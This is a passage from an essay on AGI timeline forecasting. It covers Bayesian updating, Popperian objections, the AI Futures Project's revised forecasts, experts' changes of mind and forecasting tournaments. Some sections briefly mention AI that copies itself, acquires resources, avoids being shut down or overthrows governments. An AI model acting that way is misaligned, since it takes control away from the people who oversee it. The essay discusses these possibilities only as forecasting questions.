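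Carlsmith heard a person worried about AI make the opposite mistake in 2018: "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." If finding alarming evidence would raise a person's credence, not finding it has to lower that credence.

An excuse is another way to save a belief. Suppose Clara is 60% sure that current methods will produce AGI by the end of 2030 unless something interferes. The year ends without AGI, and she says that safety rules must have slowed the companies down. How much this helps depends on how likely she thought such interference was beforehand:

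- If she had given it a 5% chance, her credence in the methods should fall to (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4), or about 7%.
- If she had given it a 50% chance, it should fall to (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4), or about 43%.

Clara could stay near 60% if there were independent evidence of interference, such as a three-year government ban on large training runs. AGI would then not have arrived whether or not the methods were good enough. But she can't justify staying near 60% if her only evidence of a slowdown is that AGI didn't arrive.

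Both believers and sceptics can prevent these arguments by naming their tests in advance. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post inspired by Carlsmith's essay, lists predictions for the following year or so, together with how its author should update if they turn out to be wrong. A fuller version would give the probability of each result with and without near-term AGI. Here is how that might look for someone who starts at 20%, again with invented numbers:

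| Test, by the end of 2027 | Chance of passing if AGI arrives by 2036 | Chance otherwise | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reliably finish a day's work inside real companies | 70% | 35% | 33% | 10% |
| An agent learns a new job from a few corrections and keeps the skill for months | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| A model sets a record on a popular mathematics benchmark | 98% | 95% | 21% | 9% |

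This forecaster should almost ignore the benchmark record, though it would probably get the most attention. The learning test is the most informative if an agent passes, but a failure would lower her credence by only eight points because she expects one. Someone with Bouchard's view would probably choose a similar test, and two people who disagree can often agree on a test even when their percentages differ. They should decide beforehand who will judge the result, since "reliably" and "a few corrections" leave room for argument.

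### The objection that these probabilities are meaningless

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper reject this whole way of thinking about AGI. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes the argument from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which begins:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
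3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The second step matters most. If people could work out today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. Popper credited Alan Turing with the technique he used to prove this formally.

In *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, tells Walker that anyone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity could be a source of energy. Deutsch applies the argument to probabilities as well as to firm predictions. Zender quotes his view that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" that new knowledge will significantly affect. Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem, and he accepts probabilities that follow from a good explanation, such as the chance that a rock from the asteroid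 belt will hit the Earth. But he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. He would presumably reject a credence in AGI by 2036 for the same reason.

One reply is that people can predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. A beginner can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to predict a single move. Such forecasts sometimes work for AI too. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, although new knowledge clearly affected the score and few of them could have said how to build the top-scoring model.

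Popper ruled out historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, and he allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Deutsch himself praised a book that had predicted that the Soviet Union would collapse around 1984. The prediction was several years early, and the collapse surely depended partly on people's ideas, but Deutsch thought the book's author had explained well why the system couldn't last.

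The objection therefore applies more strongly to some routes to AGI than to others. If current methods are enough, the forecast depends mostly on engineering, money and time. If AGI needs a discovery that nobody can yet describe, the date is much more of a guess. *Why longtermism isn't an idea* adds that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that the two differ only in degree. The essay is right that no law keeps METR's graph rising, but a forecaster who gives the trend a 40% chance of stopping by 2030 has already accounted for this.

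Another reply is that people have to act under uncertainty, whether or not they use numbers. A student choosing a career has to decide whether AGI by 2036 is likely enough to plan for. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once, such as an election or the destruction of humanity by AI. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a Popperian alternative, in which people keep proposing and criticising options, then choose the one that survives criticism best. This is good advice, but an obvious criticism of many plans is that they prepare for something that will almost certainly never happen, which is a claim about probability.

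Stating beliefs as numbers also exposes contradictions that phrases like "quite likely" and "a real chance that it won't" can hide. Suppose someone is 75% confident that AGI will arrive by 2036 and 30% confident that it won't. If she bet on those beliefs, she would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by then and $30 for one worth $100 if it doesn't. She would spend $105 and get back $100 either way.

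The objection is strongest when it concerns possibilities that nobody has thought of. People in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power, so they gave it no probability at all, not even a low one. Walker mentions the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where one can consider every possibility in advance, and large worlds, where one has to deal with problems as they arise. Savage thought that Bayesian decision theory made sense only in small worlds, and the future of AI is clearly a large one. A forecaster can reserve some credence for "something else", but can't sensibly estimate how likely a given finding would be in that case, so every likelihood ratio for AGI is rough. Ben therefore shouldn't defend his 8% against someone who says 10%, though both have a real disagreement with Anna.

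## How people and groups have changed their views

Rough numbers are still worth recording because they let people check later how far they moved and why. The best-documented case is the AI Futures Project. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has given since 2018 and that Eli Lifland has given since 2021. It gives reasons for most of the changes.

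### Five forecasts in twenty months

The group's forecasts are easy to misread because the milestone keeps changing. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than most definitions. It expects an automated coder to arrive before that, then a superhuman AI researcher.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
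|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | An argument from colleagues (Kokotajlo), a new model (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | AGI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A rebuilt model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | The same |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | METR's time horizons kept growing quickly |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more ways of forecasting it |
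| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (before: end of 2028) | 2027 (before: about 2030) | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, when he joined OpenAI. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028 because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him that AI would need extra time to get from good benchmark scores to real research. He suspected he was readier to accept this because progress from pretraining had recently slowed.

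The delay that followed in December 2025 came more from correcting mistakes than from news about AI. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder) five years later than one version of the old model. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored that research gets harder, and it had a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, limits on experiments added another, and revised estimates of other quantities added the last. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes in April, when his model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028 but he put his own median in 2030 because he didn't fully trust the model.

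Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He also wrote that in 2026 he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace or AI revenue grew at least fourfold, and later if revenue only doubled. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

The trends didn't slow, and in April he did as he had said. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland 4.5. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

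In the December forecast, Kokotajlo broke the averaging rule described in the last section. He said he had private information that favoured earlier dates, and that he expected to move toward them when he returned to the question in one to three months. If he already expected to move earlier on average, he should have done so in December.

In August the group added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. AI Futures Project quotes Kokotajlo as saying he was struck that these and the time-horizon method "independently" gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. His overall median of November 2027 was also earlier than the May 2028 date from his simplest calculation. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately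 slows AI down. Some members had already assumed this, so it is unclear how much the clarification affected the dates.

A median hides how uncertain these forecasts are. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
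| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates imply roughly a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and a lower chance of a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build. By November he thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so his odds for it had at least quadrupled in three months. METR's report was the main cause. That is a large change to base on one heavily redacted document, though he had other reasons as well.

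Mowshowitz points out that METR's finding was not entirely new. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgment the group relies on, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who had discounted Anthropic's figure because the company had a stake could still reasonably change their views when outsiders found something similar.

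Earlier changes were much larger. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, though the 2018 figure is a reconstruction and the 2020 one was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Since 2021 it has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland started at 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved to 2050 in 2022 after underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and to 2038 by January 2024. He attributes his move to 2035 later that year at least partly to spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. Few forecasters admit to that kind of influence. The move may have been reasonable if those people had good arguments, but he says he has forgotten exactly why he made it.

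### How newspapers overstated the delay

In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post published similar stories. All four compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one.

The *AI 2027* scenario was set in a year that its authors considered especially likely for AGI. One of them explains in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that most of their modes (the years they thought most likely) were around 2027 or 2028, and that their medians (the years by which they gave AGI even odds) were later. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years, from mid-2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from mid-2027 instead would wrongly give three and a half years. Lifland's median moved by three and a half years, but the same mistake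 would give seven and a half.

Some articles made this worse by attributing the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's inputs by default. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modes. It wrote to each publication, but according to the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

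A commenter in the earlier discussion added that a scenario written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will usually finish before the most likely finishing date. Suppose AGI requires three stages, each of which most likely takes one year but takes two on average because long delays are possible. A scenario that gives every stage its most likely length reaches AGI after three years. But if the stages are independent and the length of each follows a gamma distribution, the most likely total is five years, and the chance of having reached AGI doesn't hit 50% until about 5.7 years.

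### What moved individuals in 2026

For more than two decades, Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. He means what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, matching even exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He raised his estimate on 25 November, to 65% according to Inc. Russia.

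That change multiplies his odds by less than two. Staying at 50% for so long was arguably the larger update. If someone in 2001 had spread a 50% chance evenly over the years to the end of 2028, and AGI had not arrived by September 2026, their estimate for the remaining time would have fallen to about 8%. Legg expected AGI mainly in the 2020s, so his estimate would have fallen less, but he still needed good news about AI to stay at 50%. Inc. Russia and VentureBeat connect his November change with that month's results in mathematics and physics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out five days earlier. The connection is plausible, but neither outlet quotes him making it.

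Demis Hassabis shortened his estimate of when AGI will arrive twice in about a year. According to Tom's Guide, he said in December 2025 that it was five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it would come around 2030, and that autumn that it would come in 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The growing ability of AI agents seems to be part of the reason. He still thinks researchers have to solve continual learning and other problems, but he now expects that to take less time.

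Paul Christiano's forecast changed the most. In a 2023 interview, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy (Chartable, *Paul Christiano*). By November 2026, he gave a one in three chance that, unless developers slowed down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The milestones differ, but both are far beyond human ability, and the probability he gave for a single year was more than twice what he had earlier given for the period to 2030.

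BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but AI companies are also investing far more in automating it. This is an argument by analogy, and there is good reason to doubt it because AI research is hard to judge automatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points out that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano changed his timeline but kept his picture of how AI could become dangerous.

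Dwarkesh Patel kept his main objection but still changed his forecast. In June 2025, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that AI companies would not solve within a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. On the Limitless Podcast, he had suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. By November 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he maintains that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that people who think GPT-6 could already automate all office work are totally wrong. But he now also considers recursive self-improvement. If AI can speed up AI research without learning as people do, it may help researchers find the missing ability sooner.

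Ege Erdil has moved less. In April 2025 he appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode called "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". In November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says that the two agreed on much more than he had expected. Both considered 20% high enough that society needs a plan, so they disagree much less about what to do than about the technology, where their disagreement is substantial.

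Some people changed their views after using AI at work. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025 and said AGI was a decade away. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had concluded that AI was in a slump, then publicly reversed himself and named Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point. Karpathy's experience at work was excellent evidence about programming but weaker evidence about AGI. His December remarks did not include a new date for AGI.

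### When one change of mind causes another

Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in November that he had been scaring people by saying AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. Then he heard at Christiano's lectures that it might take 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Two days later he was due to tell the leaders of all 27 EU countries.

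The mathematician Olle Häggström reacted similarly. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he says recent events had already led him to think that enormous changes might come within months, and that Christiano's interview pushed him further. He gives the interview considerable weight because of Christiano's qualifications.

Deferring to a well-informed person is often sensible, but it means that the opinions of Christiano, Hinton and Häggström are not independent. METR's report also prompted many of November's other changes. Mother Jones describes the people who study these risks as a small world, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. These connections don't make any of them wrong, but they do make a wave of shorter timelines in one month weaker evidence than the number of people in it suggests.

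### Hinton and Hofstadter in 2023

Hinton first changed his mind about how brains and computers learn, and then about how soon general-purpose AI would arrive. Until early 2023 he thought it was 20 to 50 years away. In May 2023, after leaving Google, he estimated five to 20 years, without much confidence.

For decades Geoffrey Hinton had assumed that the brain learned in a better way than artificial neural networks, and that making networks more like brains would improve them. He came to suspect that the artificial networks had the better way of learning. Language models stored far more knowledge than a person does in far fewer connections. Identical copies of a digital model could learn from different data and then share what they had learned by exchanging their weights, which people can't do. He was also impressed when one of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny. He had changed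 his mind about a technical question, whether existing methods were good enough.

Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his view of the mind. In June 2022 he published an article arguing that GPT-3 was hollow. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity.

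He had long believed that thinking required loops, in which a system perceives and responds to its own activity. The networks inside language models pass signals in one direction to produce each word, so he had not expected them to do anything that looked like deep thought. Their success made him wonder whether the human mind was less complex than he had imagined.

Someone could reply that a model does have a loop, because it feeds each word it writes back into itself. Even so, an engineering result clearly changed Hofstadter's belief about what minds need. His belief implied a prediction about which machines would perform well, and that prediction was wrong. Feser's argument about determinate content implies no such prediction, so no model could change his mind in the same way.

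### Sceptics who held firm

Yann LeCun's main objection has hardly changed. He thinks that systems trained mainly on text can't acquire the understanding of the physical world that animals have, and that AI needs world models. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly.

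The failed example counts against his claim about what text can teach, but his broader claim doesn't depend on it, because a system can describe a moving table and still be unable to clear one. He made the same argument about driving, a task AI still hasn't mastered, when he replied to Musk after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

LeCun is also less sceptical about dates than his reputation suggests. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that this was not far from Sam Altman's estimate. His doubts are mostly about language models. He could be right about those and AGI could still arrive soon through the methods he prefers.

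Bouchard seems to have become more confident that AGI is not near. In November 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%, and later put the chance within ten years at much less than 0.01%. If 0.1% had been a best guess, a drop that large would require evidence at least ten times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. But "below 0.1%" also covers 0.001%, so Bouchard may only have stated the same belief more exactly. Bouchard's reason for doubting near-term AGI is still that current systems learn too slowly.

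A credence that low is hard to defend even for someone who finds this argument strong. Suppose Bouchard is 99% sure that AGI within ten years requires a breakthrough in learning, and gives such a breakthrough a 1% chance of arriving in time. That alone contributes about 1% to the probability of AGI. If AGI has a 10% chance in the remaining 1% of cases, where no breakthrough is needed, that adds another 0.1%. To get much below 0.01%, Bouchard would have to be far more certain both that a breakthrough is needed and that it won't arrive in time.

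Marcus treats recent progress as support for his own position. He had long recommended combining models with conventional software, which he credits for much of the improvement. In May 2026 he added that Claude Mythos was close to the existing trend on a broader index of ability. He also says his well-known essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was about the limits of scaling alone. If conventional software did cause the improvement, that supports his view of which methods work, but it doesn't make AGI any further away.

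### A change of values

Eliezer Yudkowsky's most important change of mind was about whether a superintelligence would do what was right, not when it would arrive. In the late 1990s he wanted to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build it. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so he saw building one quickly as a moral duty.

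Within a few years he had rejected that step. He came to think that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a system could be extremely good at achieving goals that leave no room for people. The institute shifted its work to making AI safe. Writing in *Time* magazine in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

He could have made this reversal without changing his forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. He still believed that it was possible and would transform the world, but he now expected the result to be disastrous by default. His case shows why "believer" is a poor label for anyone's politics, since a person who expects AGI by 2030 may want either to speed it up or to stop it.

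### Experiments on persuasion

People choose what they read and whom they argue with, so we can't tell from individual stories how well argument changes minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this directly in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialized in particular risks such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

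The participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers mixed the two groups within teams. Finally, each team could read another team's arguments. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for writing persuasive explanations.

Experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament exchanged millions of words and barely converged. They disagreed most about AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers were puzzled that neither group gave the other's judgment more weight.

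In the spring of 2023 the institute tried a more focused design. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks. They read each other's best arguments, talked with outside experts and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Their median estimates of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 changed as follows:

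| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups shrank by about a fifth in percentage points. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end, so a very large disagreement remained.

The participants expected fairly similar things to happen before 2030, and their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. The best crux they found was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving roughly a 30% chance of some extremely bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how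 quickly the world can change, which supports Fisher and Severini's emphasis on historical premises.

These experiments were about catastrophe, and a person can expect AGI soon without expecting one. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, nearly everyone in the experiments was paid, patient and used to changing forecasts, so ordinary arguments online probably persuade even fewer people.

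The institute returned to the 2022 forecasts in 2025, when the answers to some short-term questions were known. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI did win gold, so the experts were closer, though both groups had thought it unlikely. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy also had no clear connection with how much long-term risk they expected, so the results did not settle whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

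### Who publishes a change of mind

New AI abilities seem to have changed people's minds more than arguments did. Hinton, Hofstadter and Karpathy all changed their views after seeing what models could do, and Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts in April 2026 because measured trends continued. Arguments worked best between people who already shared a way of forecasting. Lifland and Jurkovic could shift Kokotajlo's forecast by a year because all three thought about AGI in terms of benchmarks and the gaps that would remain after AI mastered them. The sceptical superforecasters did not share a way of forecasting with the people trying to persuade them.

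People also changed their premises about technology far more often than their metaphysical ones. Of the people described here, only Hofstadter clearly revised a belief about what a mind requires, perhaps because most of the others already accepted that AGI was possible.

These patterns come from a biased sample. People rarely write essays about small changes, such as moving their median estimate from 2041 to 2040, and journalists prefer to quote experts who are frightened rather than those who are slightly less so. Suppose that among people who follow AI, 60 move sharply towards earlier dates and 40 towards later ones. If half of the first group announce the change but only a tenth of the second do, the public would see 30 people move towards earlier dates and four towards later ones. Earlier dates would then account for 88% of the announced changes but only 60% of all the changes.

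Sceptics who quietly become less sure are missing too, as are believers who lose interest and return to other work. Surveys that repeat a question to the same people avoid most of this problem, because they also record people whose views hardly changed. AI Impacts has a long series of surveys, but each relies on whichever researchers reply. In spring 2026, less than a year after its expert panel's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from that survey for the first time.
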